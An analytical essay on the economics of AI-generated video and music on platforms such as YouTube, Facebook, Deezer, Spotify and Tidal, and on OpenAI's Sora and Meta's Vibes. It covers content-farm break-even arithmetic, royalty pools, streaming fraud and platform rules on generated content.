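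A content farm breaks even when its hit rate reaches c/(wV), where c is the cost of a clip, w is the payment per view and V is the number of views a hit draws. The farm doesn't need to know beforehand what people want, because it can post many variations, see which one catches on and make more like it.

A farm also finds generation profitable sooner than the platform itself would. For the platform, the break-even rule requires N > c/(r(s − d)) views per clip. The farm loses nothing when a human creator's video goes unwatched, so it needs only

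N > c / (r(1 − d)s),

which is always a smaller number, because s − ds is larger than s − d. For the $1 clip and the 30% loss estimated from the Chinese logs, the farm needs about 1,590 views and the platform 3,330. At a loss of 60%, where the platform never recovers its cost, the farm still profits once it passes 2,780 views. A site that pays uploaders the standard share can thus end up hosting a great deal of generated video that it would never have chosen to make.

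The Shorts pool probably shifts payments further toward content farms. YouTube pays the same amount for every engaged view in a country, whatever that view earned in advertising. If half of the views are of human-made clips that bring in £1.00 per thousand, and half are of generated clips that bring in £0.70, the pool averages £0.85 and every creator gets about 38p per thousand views. Without pooling, the human creators would have received 45p and the farms about 32p. Farms in a pool can therefore lower other creators' earnings without taking any of their viewers, much as a newcomer does on a music service. The size of the effect depends on how much ad revenue varies from clip to clip, which only YouTube can see.

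The coming floor of 10 million views in 90 days also suits bulk publishers. Someone who posts three Shorts a week would need an average of roughly 256,000 views on about 39 clips, while a farm that posts 50 a day would need about 2,200 views per clip. Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026) reports that in October 2026 YouTube also began testing a monthly bonus for a consistent upload schedule, with more for views. A regular schedule is easy to automate, but the test is by invitation, so YouTube can exclude farms.

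### Counting the farms

At the end of 2025 Kapwing, a company that sells online video-editing software, examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found that 278 of them (1.9%) posted only AI-generated video. Those channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated that they earned about $117 million a year (Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). Kapwing also found that more than 20% of what YouTube showed to new viewers was "slop," meaning low-quality generated content made to collect views.

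The view and subscriber counts are much more reliable than the earnings figure. Outsiders can see a channel's views but not whether YouTube pays it, or how much. Even if all 63 billion views had come within one year, $117 million would mean $1.86 per thousand views, several times the roughly 40p in YouTube's Shorts example. That rate is plausible if the channels mostly post long videos but unlikely if they mostly post Shorts.

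The sampling has biases in both directions. Taking 100 channels from every country gives small countries as much weight as large ones, even though a channel can reach the top 100 in a small country with a modest audience. On the other hand, Kapwing left out channels that mix generated and human-made video, as well as every farm too small for the top 100. If the estimate is roughly right, these 278 channels received only about half a percent of what YouTube pays out in an average year, but that is some $420,000 each, a very good living for whoever runs the channel.

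The 20% figure applies to new viewers, before the recommender has data on their tastes. In the Chinese logs, exposure to slop seems to fall after people swipe past it, so someone with a long YouTube history may see far less of it, or far more if they like it.

### Paid falsehoods on Facebook

Fact-checkers have looked at the same incentive on Facebook, where content farms often post hoaxes. In May 2026, a page called PH News Now posted clips of a fake news anchor telling Filipino parents that they could register online for 8,000 to 10,000 pesos toward their children's school costs, aid that did not exist. In *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, Docot (2026) reports that the page was created on April 21 and identifies six such clips, each uploaded twice within four days. Together they drew more than 1.5 million views and about 11,000 shares.

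Docot, who reports for the Philippine fact-checking organization VERA Files, concludes that the page was built for revenue. The view count supports that only indirectly, because a page needs reach to earn payments from Meta but can have reach without being paid. The clips also sent parents to a form, which could have been useful to a fraudster even without those payments. The evidence on other pages is more direct. At least five that VERA Files had repeatedly flagged for disinformation had active monetization status, two of them since 2019.

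The nonprofit What To Fix did a more systematic audit with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organization that rates posts for Meta. They took the 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025, and compared the dates of its "false" ratings with an archive of Meta's lists of the pages it pays. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) reports that 51 of the pages, or 18%, had joined at least one payment program. Nine had received invitations to Content Monetization, including the most fact-checked page, with 464 fact-checks.

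Meta's policy allows it to cut off accounts that repeatedly share false material, but What To Fix found no consistent relation between the number of false ratings and a loss of pay. One page collected 30 false ratings before Meta acted. Of the pages that lost their pay, 84% got it back, more than half of them within a month and some within two days. These figures describe a few dozen pages at most, from a single fact-checker in one small market, and Meta may have been counting ratings by other fact-checkers or letting old ones expire. Meta did not answer the researchers' questions. The audit is evidence about how Meta enforces its payment rules, but it provides no evidence about AI because it didn't separate generated posts from others.

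Meta has since stopped using fact-checkers' ratings in the United States, after announcing in January 2025 that it would end its partnerships with them. Nieman Lab noted that Meta was expanding its bonuses for popular posts at the same time. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a ProPublica investigation from that period that found 95 pages with 7.7 million followers regularly posting invented headlines. After a review, Meta removed 81 of them because fake accounts ran them or because they posed as American while posting about politics and social issues, not because the headlines were false.

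### YouTube's rules on mass-produced video

YouTube has gone further than Meta in writing rules against content farming itself. On July 15, 2025, it renamed its rule on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and said the rule covered mass-produced videos. PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* quotes the company as still allowing creators to use AI tools "to enhance their storytelling" without losing eligibility for pay.

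In January 2026 YouTube went beyond withholding payments and deleted 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, also reports that by June YouTube was testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. A survey can measure satisfaction, which viewing logs miss, but it is unreliable for identifying AI videos because people often misjudge whether a video is generated. Constantin reports concerns about the survey's accuracy and about whether Google will use the answers to train its own video models.

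"Faceless" creators, who never appear on camera and may, for instance, narrate over pictures or recordings, are most at risk from a mistaken verdict. Many worked this way long before AI video existed. According to Constantin, some whose videos are entirely human-made say YouTube's recommender now favors hosts who show their faces. They offer no measurements, and a channel can lose viewers for many other reasons. But the complaint is plausible, since a slideshow with a voice-over looks much the same whether a person spent two days making it or a program generated it in a minute.

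In July 2026 YouTube rewrote its monetization rule again, under three headings. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) lists the headings and quotes a spokesperson saying "this is not a new policy."

- Generic or repetitive content, such as one storyline repeated with the same outcome across many videos.
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content, such as animals in exaggerated peril or unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock.
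- AI personas on sensitive topics, such as a generated "doctor" who gives medical advice.

YouTube may still enforce the same rule as before, but it now describes the offense differently. Until the summer, the policy focused on how a video was made and barred content "easily replicable at scale." The current wording focuses more on the audience. Videos must not "feel repetitive to viewers after watching several videos in a row," and they should provide a satisfying experience. This change makes sense when almost anything can be replicated at scale. But it also allows content farms whose clips vary enough to keep people interested, which better generators would make easy. AI personas are the only content the rule bars because of what it is, and only when they pose as experts on subjects such as health, law, money or politics.

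YouTube's reviewers judge a channel on only part of its material, which may include its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos that account for most of its watch time, and its titles and descriptions. A human creator who doesn't appear on camera can use that material to defend the channel. A content farm can instead abandon its channel and open another, although YouTube forbids this and may terminate all of the owner's channels for it.

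### What a farm's views are worth to the platform

Content farms in YouTube's revenue-sharing Partner Program receive the same percentage as other creators, so YouTube saves nothing on their views. If a human-made Short earns $2 per thousand views, YouTube keeps $1.10. If a generated Short earns 30% less, YouTube keeps $0.77, so it loses about 33 cents for every thousand views that move from human creators to a farm.

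To make up for that, more than 30% of the farm's views would have to come from time that people would otherwise have spent elsewhere. (In general, this fraction has to exceed d.) The Chinese logs give little reason to expect that many additional views, since extra generated uploads mostly took views from other generated videos. An app that is short of videos might gain much more from generated uploads.

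The cost of policing is the other reason for YouTube to tolerate content farms. According to Tubefilter, YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day. At an assumed ten cents per video, checking them all would cost $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. The direct return would be much smaller. If all 63 billion views of Kapwing's 278 channels had gone to human-made Shorts instead, YouTube would have kept about $21 million more at the rates above. In effect, YouTube checks only the 3 million creators in its Partner Program, which costs much less.

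This arithmetic leaves out the effects YouTube probably cares about most, which are those on advertisers and viewers. Advertisers who find their ads beside a video about a fake celebrity death may cut their spending across the whole site, and YouTube warns creators that everyone's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust. Viewers who tire of slop may also open the app less often.

YouTube keeps more of the revenue from a farm's Shorts when it doesn't pay the farm. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* notes that the payment rules affect revenue and not whether videos stay online. If YouTube cuts off a farm but leaves its Shorts in the feed, it keeps the full $1.40 per thousand views before any music costs, compared with $1.10 from a human-made Short. It also owes no share to a new farm that hasn't met the entry requirement, which from February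 2027 will be 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. On these assumptions, a farm's clips will have brought in about $28,000 by the time it qualifies. On long videos, too, YouTube reserves the right to run ads on channels outside the program without paying them, as its *Updated Terms of Service FAQs* explains.

We shouldn't infer that YouTube withholds payment in order to collect this money, because a farm that earns nothing will usually stop making videos, and YouTube gave up whatever revenue the 16 deleted channels were bringing in. But YouTube still has a financial reason to prefer withholding payment, since deleting a farm ends the site's revenue from the farm's old videos, while refusing to pay the farm increases it. Anyone judging how seriously a platform takes slop should therefore look at what it removes or stops recommending, as well as what it declines to pay for.

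### Bidding for people

In late 2026, platforms were outbidding one another for particular human creators, which suggests that generated video was not yet a good replacement for them. Instagram offered selected YouTubers between $50,000 and $500,000 to post their long videos to Features, its new format for videos of up to 90 minutes. *Instagram Features* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from a Business Insider report that relied on people familiar with the deals, and Meta has confirmed only that confidential deals exist.

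Instagram's offers aren't exclusive. It wants the videos on the same day they appear on YouTube, so it would be paying for something its users can already watch elsewhere. At the $5.50 per thousand views that creators earn on the hypothetical video site described at the start, someone would need about 91 million views to make $500,000. Paying that much makes sense only if the creator brings an audience. Rochet and Tirole's "marquee" users get better terms for this reason, and a farm with a thousand interchangeable clips has no such following.

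Other platforms are also paying creators. Facebook has offered established TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month to post Reels, according to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. The offer runs for three months and requires at least 15 Reels in 30 days, which may include AI-generated material as long as it is original to the creator. Meta evidently wants these creators and their followings, and is relaxed about how they make the videos. *Creatorverse* (Cobb, 2026) mentions reports that YouTube has been paying creators not to work with streaming services. YouTube also expects to pay creators more in 2027 than in 2026, though it announced this alongside the higher entry requirements.

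Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has described paying for video by performance as "ROI negative," meaning that it costs the company more than it brings in. Instagram keeps only a small program of that kind. Mosseri didn't blame content farms in the remarks that Dina reports, but farms depend on performance payments and can't collect money from deals with named people. A platform that moved its budget from open programs to individual deals would shut out most farms without having to detect AI. It would also shut out unknown human creators, including those who might have become the next people worth half a million dollars.

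## Generated music and shared royalty pools

Music services depend on performance payments even more than video sites do, because they pay for most of their music from subscription-funded royalty pools. Generated tracks in such a pool take money from musicians, but the service's share stays the same unless it pays less for those tracks.

### Who gains from a generated play

Suppose a service takes in $100, keeps $30 and pays $70 to rights holders by share of plays. If generated tracks from outside uploaders account for 10% of plays, the uploaders collect $7 and human artists get $63 instead of $70. The service still pays out $70 and keeps $30.

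The result changes if the service owns the tracks, licenses them for less than the pool rate or refuses to pay for them.

| How the service treats the 10 generated plays | Human artists get | Suppliers of generated tracks get | Service keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the normal rate | $63 | $7 | $30 |
| Licenses the tracks at half the normal rate | $63 | $3.50 | $33.50 |
| Owns the tracks | $63 | – | $37, minus the cost of making them |
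| Pays nothing but still counts the plays | $63 | $0 | $37 |
| Pays nothing and ignores the plays | $70 | $0 | $30 |

If P is the royalty pool, g is the generated share of plays, and k is the fraction of the normal rate that the service pays for those plays, the service saves P·g·(1 − k). Human artists lose P·g whatever k is, unless the service leaves generated plays out of the count when it divides the pool.

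A music subscriber pays the same fee however much she listens, so a service loses no revenue from her dislike of generated tracks until she cancels, unlike an ad-funded video site. In the example, a service that owned the generated tracks would still gain financially unless it lost more than 19% of its revenue. At an assumed royalty of 0.35 cents a play, a track that costs $1 to generate recovers that cost after about 290 plays, compared with 1,430 views for the $1 video clip.

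These savings depend on contracts that let the service count its own or discounted tracks in the total. Record companies negotiate those contracts and have a strong incentive to resist such terms.

### Cheaper tracks on Spotify's playlists

Spotify found a way to pay less for some of its music before generators could supply it. *Mood machine*, by the music journalist Liz Pelly, draws on more than a hundred interviews, including some with former Spotify employees, and describes a program named Perfect Fit Content. According to *mood machine* (2026), a blog post about the book, outside companies supplied tracks by "ghost artists" at heavily discounted royalty rates, and Spotify used them to fill playlists. These tracks often replaced music by known artists, according to CDM's *Liz Pelly’s Spotify book reveals how company uses ghost content*.

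People made this stock music, and the program began before generated music was common. The program is evidence that a subscription service will try to get the saving in the table's second row, but not that Spotify has filled playlists with generated tracks to save money.

Spotify executives defended the program by saying that people who play such playlists are "half-listening anyway," according to the blog's second-hand account. In 2017, after press reports about unknown artists on its playlists, Spotify denied ever creating fake artists and said it licensed all its music from rights holders. That denial doesn't contradict Pelly's account, because buying cheap tracks from an outside company is also licensing.

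If the executives were right about their listeners, generated music is most likely to succeed on playlists for sleep, study or dinner, where the service picks the tracks and few people care who made them. But the extra saving from AI may be modest, because human-made stock music is already cheap. If suppliers accept half the normal rate, the service in the example saves $3.50. Paying a tenth of the normal rate for generated tracks would raise the saving to $6.30.

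### Many uploads and few plays

Deezer, a French music service, has published the longest series of figures on generated music. It built its own detector and has scanned uploads since January 2025.

| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | more than 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
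| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | under 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The October figures come from Wendel's (2026) Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Most of the earlier figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

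Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, reports a similar influx. According to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026), 43% of the tracks Tidal received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, and the share exceeded 60% on November 6, 2026.

Uploads count only new tracks, while plays cover the whole catalog, including decades of music that people already love. New human-made tracks by unknown bands get very few plays too. It would be fairer to compare generated tracks with human-made tracks uploaded in the same month, but Deezer's figures don't allow that.

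On Tidal, 96% of generated tracks have never been played, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*. An uploader who spends almost nothing on each track can afford to have most go unplayed, just as a video content farm can afford to have most of its videos go unwatched.

Deezer also lowers the share of plays that go to generated tracks by keeping those it detects out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. A service without that rule might see more listening to them. However, a caption accompanying *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) describes consumption as largely similar in disclosures by Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify.

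Listeners' attitudes probably matter less than surveys suggest, because many people don't notice generated tracks. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, published in November 2026 by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. About three quarters of those who use music services thought their playlists contained no fully generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined it from other services in October, and found at least one such track in 57% of them. A library of hundreds of tracks counts toward that 57% even if only one is generated, so the finding is still consistent with generated music receiving 1% to 3% of plays.

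Deezer also says that 97% of people in its 2025 survey couldn't tell generated from human-made music in a test with two generated songs and one real one. Random guessing on each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time. A success rate of 3% suggests that these particular songs misled people, or that many didn't commit to an answer, so the result is weak evidence about generated music in general.

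People can dislike the idea of generated music even if they can't tell it from human-made music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which listeners' interest in AI music fell between May and November, mostly because people who had felt positive about it turned negative. About a third of listeners were indifferent.

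### Fake plays

Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalog.

Fraud is profitable because a subscription allows unlimited plays, while the pool pays for each play. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, $7 of which goes into the pool, and an ordinary subscriber plays 2,000 tracks a month. Each play is then worth 0.35 cents. A bot that plays its owner's tracks 20,000 times a month, about once every two minutes, earns its owner $70 for a $10 fee. The fake account adds $7 to the pool and takes out $70, so other rights holders lose $63, while the service still keeps its $3.

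Generated music makes bot plays easier to hide. A bot that played one unknown song 20,000 times would stand out, but the same plays spread over 5,000 tracks come to four each. The law firm Venable (2026) also lists very short tracks among the tricks, since more plays fit into an hour.

The 85% figure describes plays, not uploads, so it doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that fraud is the main purpose of uploading generated music. If most generated tracks on Deezer get no plays, as on Tidal, many uploaders may be hoping for a hit or sharing a song they made for fun. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if the industry takes the problem seriously.

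Generated tracks can't account for most of the fraud on Deezer either. If they make up 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those plays are fake, they produce between 11% and 32% of all fake plays. The other fake plays are of music that the detector doesn't flag.

Deezer doesn't pay for the fake plays it catches. On these figures, real listening to generated tracks would take $0.11 to $0.34 from a $70 pool. Without fraud detection, the loss would be $0.70 to $2.10. Both ranges are well below the $7 in the invented example, and the difference between the two ranges depends mostly on how well the service detects bots.

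### What the services do about it

By December 2026 most large music services had rules on generated music. The rules usually apply only to tracks that AI made entirely, not to tracks by musicians who used AI as a tool.

| Service | Rule for fully generated tracks |
|---|---|
| Tidal | Rejects and removes them from December 9, 2026 |
| YouTube | Hosts them and shares ad revenue, but pays nothing from subscriptions |
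| Deezer | Labels them and leaves them out of recommendations; deletes those that uploaders use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months |
| Spotify | Marks AI artists with an "AI Persona" badge, keeps them out of recommendations and removes spam |
| Apple Music | Labels them if the supplier discloses the use of AI |

YouTube announced its change on December 4. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that music executives had lobbied the company for months. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's relations with record companies, declined to say how much generated music the site holds and said that the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far. His description of the effect fits the small sums calculated from Deezer's figures.

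If YouTube still counted the plays it doesn't pay for when dividing the royalty pool, it would keep the money for those plays and earn more as its subscribers played more generated music. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes YouTube as saying that the rule "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists," which suggests that YouTube ignores those plays and divides the same pool among the remaining tracks. In that case, the rule costs YouTube nothing and doesn't directly earn it anything.

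YouTube's decision to leave ad revenue alone is consistent with this, since the ad money a generated song earns doesn't come out of a pool that other musicians share. YouTube has therefore acted where the labels had the strongest complaint and where the rule cost it the least.

In Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, from August 2026, Tom May argues that subscription services fight generated content because it takes money from their best artists, while YouTube earns from any video that people watch. YouTube's December rule applies only to subscriptions, which supports this distinction. But May doesn't explain why artists' losses would matter to a subscription service. Generated tracks reduce what artists earn but not what the service earns, so the service has a reason to act only if artists, record companies or subscribers can penalize it for not acting.

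Tidal's ban seems to go further than its finances require. It had already stopped paying royalties on generated tracks in the summer, so deleting them returns no more money to artists. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal, said that labeling the tracks and withholding royalties had not been enough. Deleting them also reduces clutter and storage and helps Tidal's reputation among musicians, which may matter a lot to a small service with few other ways to stand out. Tidal expects to delete 29 million tracks, or about 27 million by Resnikoff's count. If 96% of them have no plays, few listeners will notice.

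Such a ban harms musicians whose work the detector misjudges. If Deezer's detector were wrong about one human-made track in 1,000, it would mislabel roughly 90 tracks on a day when half of its 180,000 uploads were generated. Those musicians would lose recommendations on Deezer and be removed from Tidal. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, calls automated detectors deeply flawed and links to a report that YouTube had to restore payments to a man with ALS who speaks with an AI voice.

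Uploaders can also exploit the definition. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, notes that YouTube's category is narrow because it covers only tracks generated entirely by AI. Humming over a generated song for a minute may restore its right to royalties, so the rule probably deters bulk uploaders more than it deters people who will do a little work on each track.

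Spotify mostly restricts promotion rather than pay. In October 2026 it said that it had kept more than 50 million spam or slop tracks out of recommendations that year, and separately that it had removed more than 75 million from the service. According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), Spotify gave no period for the 75 million. Giella describes the 75 million as AI tracks, but Spotify calls them spam, which people can also make by hand, so the figure isn't a count of generated music.

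Removing a track from recommendations cuts its plays without requiring Spotify to decide whether the track deserves royalties. It also relies on the same control over playlists that made Perfect Fit Content possible. A service that can demote other people's generated tracks can also promote tracks that it licenses cheaply, and outsiders would find it hard to tell from the playlists which it was doing. Apple's labels give the company the least control, because they depend on suppliers to disclose their use of AI.

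### The record companies' position

The record companies that want generated tracks out of the royalty pools have also licensed music to companies that make song generators. In October 2025 Universal settled its copyright suit against one of them, Udio, and agreed to license music for a new Udio service. Warner reached agreements with Udio and its rival Suno the following month. Under the Universal agreement, songs made on Udio are to stay there, which keeps them out of the pools at Spotify and elsewhere.

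Universal has meanwhile sued DistroKid, which delivers independent musicians' tracks to streaming services, over AI slop. In December 2026, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. The record companies' actions are consistent if they object to generated music that competes for royalties without paying them. An unlicensed track in the pool reduces what a record company's artists earn without giving the company the share of the generator's revenue that a license would.

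Unlike video sites, music services therefore depend on a few powerful suppliers. Many subscribers would cancel if a service lost the catalog of Universal, Sony or Warner, so these labels are in a much stronger position than the lone artist in Paris and Benghozi's example. YouTube also needs licenses for the songs in ordinary videos and Shorts, and it paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025.

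This leverage may protect even background music, which a service could replace most easily. A record company negotiates with a service over both its famous and obscure songs, so it can use the famous ones to win terms that limit cheap substitutes on sleep and study playlists. Independent musicians benefit only when those terms also cover them. Video creators mostly deal with platforms individually and have no comparable organization to bargain for them.

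## Feeds and search answers generated by the platform itself

Most of the generated music and video described so far came from outside uploaders. Three large companies have instead shown users the output of their own models. OpenAI launched Sora, a social app in which its model made every video. Meta added Vibes, a feed of generated clips, to its Meta AI app. Google places a generated summary above its links to other people's pages. In each case the company runs the generator and pays for the computing, though users of Sora and Vibes still type the requests.

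### Sora's rise and closure

OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025, by invitation only, on iPhones in the United States and Canada. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), users could make clips with sound, remix one another's clips, and put themselves or consenting friends into new ones. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, but the surge in downloads was brief.

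The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that worldwide downloads of OpenAI's Sora app grew from half a million in September to 2.5 million in October and 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January (Neowin, *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*). Ubergizmo (2026), also using Appfigures data, reports 3.3 million downloads at the November peak and 1.1 million in February.

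Sora's daily use fell along with its downloads. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the app grew to about a million users after launch, then dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered. By then people had downloaded it more than ten million times, so about one download in twenty was in use on a given day. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites a separate estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March. If both counts are about right, the average user opened Sora on roughly three days that month.

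OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, 2026. The app stopped working on April 26, less than seven months after its launch.

### Two very different cost figures

Press reports put the cost of running Sora at either $15 million or $1 million a day. Neither number comes from OpenAI's accounts.

The larger one is a Forbes calculation from late 2025, quoted by Windows Central. Forbes assumed that the app had 4.5 million users, that a quarter of them posted an average of ten videos a day, and that each video cost $1.30 to make. That comes to 11.3 million videos and nearly $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated the $1.30 for a ten-second clip, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, which doubts the calculation's precision.

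The smaller figure, from the Wall Street Journal, measures the app's losses rather than its costs. According to Kotaku, the Journal attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter." That person may have seen real accounts, but readers can't check what the figure includes.

Most of the gap could come from the number of users. Forbes's 4.5 million looks more like a count of people who had the app than of people who opened it on a given day. With the Journal's 500,000 daily users, a quarter of them posting five videos each, the same method gives about $0.8 million a day. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes roughly that many free videos a day. Other inputs would fit the Journal's figure equally well, so this doesn't confirm the explanation, but the two reports are compatible if Forbes's estimate is adjusted to count only daily users.

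Revenue offset little of either figure. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App Following Six Months of Controversy* reports that the app took in roughly $2.1 million from in-app purchases. That would cover about two days of losses at the Journal's rate. Most of Sora's income came from people who paid for ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them subscribed for the videos.

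Advertising could not have closed the gap. At the $2 per thousand views assumed earlier for short videos, a $1.30 clip needs 650 views to cover its cost, even with no creator to pay. A clip that someone sends to three friends earns less than a cent. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that so many people were making jokes for a few friends that there was "no ad model that can support the cost," and that some users would have to pay. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable" on October 30, when downloads were still rising.

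The loss alone doesn't explain the closure, because OpenAI was shorter of computing than of money. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, and OpenAI was then completing a funding round of more than $120 billion, according to an extract from The Verge published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that the company was narrowing its focus as demand for computing grew. According to the Journal, OpenAI moved the capacity to coding, business and agent products, where competition from Anthropic was growing. It had also begun to worry that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage its brand.

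For a company short of chips, the break-even rule has to count the cost of a clip as whatever those chips would have earned doing something else. That cost can rise if other uses of the chips gain value faster than generation gets cheaper. The same clip costs less for a company with chips to spare.

### What OpenAI said the feed would optimize

OpenAI presented Sora's feed as different from other social media, writing at launch that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to "maximize creation, not consumption." By default, the feed favored people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the system predicted the user would take as inspiration for their own. Users could instruct the recommender in plain language. OpenAI also promised to ask users about their wellbeing periodically and to limit by default how many videos teenagers saw in a day.

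OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals the recommender could use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, the author's followers and, unless the user switched it off, the user's ChatGPT history. Most of these are the engagement data that any recommender learns from. Sora's recommender differed in predicting whether someone would like a video and want to "riff off" it. OpenAI didn't give the weight of each signal, so outsiders couldn't tell how closely the ranking followed the stated aim.

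Remixes are recorded behavior, like watch time, so they too are a proxy objective. A video that invites imitation would score well even if nobody was glad to have seen it. Ubergizmo reports that deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures soon filled the app. A ranking that favored remixes might have helped these clips spread, though people may just have liked making them.

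Altman set a more demanding goal in *Sora 2*, a post on his own blog. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that the app had made their lives better. If not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. He wrote that it was easy to imagine everyone being pulled into an "RL-optimized slop feed" (RL, reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding it for chosen outcomes). But he also promised that OpenAI would help users who "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry," so the goal depended on taking people's word for what they wanted. OpenAI announced the closure almost exactly six months after the launch, but the reason it gave was its need for computing power, not the result of any such check.

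OpenAI's goal of maximizing creation also raised its costs, though it was probably better for users than maximizing watch time. Suppose 100 people each watch 50 clips a day, which would earn $10 from ads at $2 per thousand views. If one of them makes a clip, generation costs $1.30. If thirty do, it costs $39. The ad revenue would cover only about seven clips a day. Altman told Stratechery that "30-something percent" of active users were making videos in the first few days, compared with the interviewer's rule of thumb of 1% for social media.

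AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention, and potentially advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube and Meta. OpenAI had said it planned only to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded capacity. The app closed before anyone could see whether advertising would change what the feed optimized.

### Vibes and Meta's new supply

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos, on September 25, 2025, five days before Sora. Users could make a video from scratch, start from their own material or remix a clip from the feed, then share the result there or post it elsewhere (Tuoi Tre News, *Meta unveils new AI video feed Vibes*, 2025). The feed sits at the center of the Meta AI app, according to MediaBrief's *Meta launches ‘Vibes,’ a feed of AI-generated short videos*, and Meta planned to personalize it over time.

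People who wanted Meta's chatbot therefore saw the feed whether or not they wanted it. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes downloading the app and landing in an endless stream of videos. The first showed a breakdancing mouse and had 1,000 likes and 12 comments, and most of the comments made no sense.

In its October 2025 call with investors, Meta reported growth but not how many people used the feed. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that media generation in the app had risen more than tenfold since the launch and that people had made over 20 billion images across all of Meta's products (PPC Land, 2025). Meta did not give the starting figure for the tenfold rise, and the app had just begun opening on a video generator. The company said that retention was "looking good so far" and that usage was growing quickly week over week, according to TipRanks.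 Sora's downloads were also climbing steeply that month, so early growth is weak evidence about whether people stay.

In a transcript published by Meta (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described two eras of social media, the first made up of posts by friends and family and the second beginning when Meta added creators' content. He said AI would add "yet another huge corpus of content on top of those." He also expected better recommendation systems to become more valuable as the amount of generated content grew.

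Viewers' time doesn't grow to match the supply of content, so generated content added "on top of" the existing supply must displace some of what people already watch unless it keeps them in the app for longer. How much it displaces depends on the recommender. On the Chinese short-video platform, the recommender gave generated clips less and less exposure as their number grew.

Meta also has little to save on creators' pay. Reels was bringing in more than $50 billion a year at the time of the call. Facebook's total payments to creators in 2025 were about 6% of that, and Instagram pays few creators by performance. Under the break-even rule, with creator pay at that share of revenue, generated clips could never be profitable if viewers disliked them enough to cut revenue by 30%, the estimate from the Chinese logs. Meta must therefore have another reason for Vibes. It might hope that generated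 clips will suit individual tastes better, bring people to its chatbot or supply cheap training data on what people like.

Vibes outlasted Sora. In March 2026, Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that it was "apparently still around" and that users were abusing it. Meta kept developing the technology behind such feeds, and in July it announced its own image and video generators in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. The image tool draws on Instagram for context. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s new AI option allows remixes of public IG posts*, people could tag an Instagram profile to use its pictures in what they generated, so creators' public posts became source material for other people's posts.

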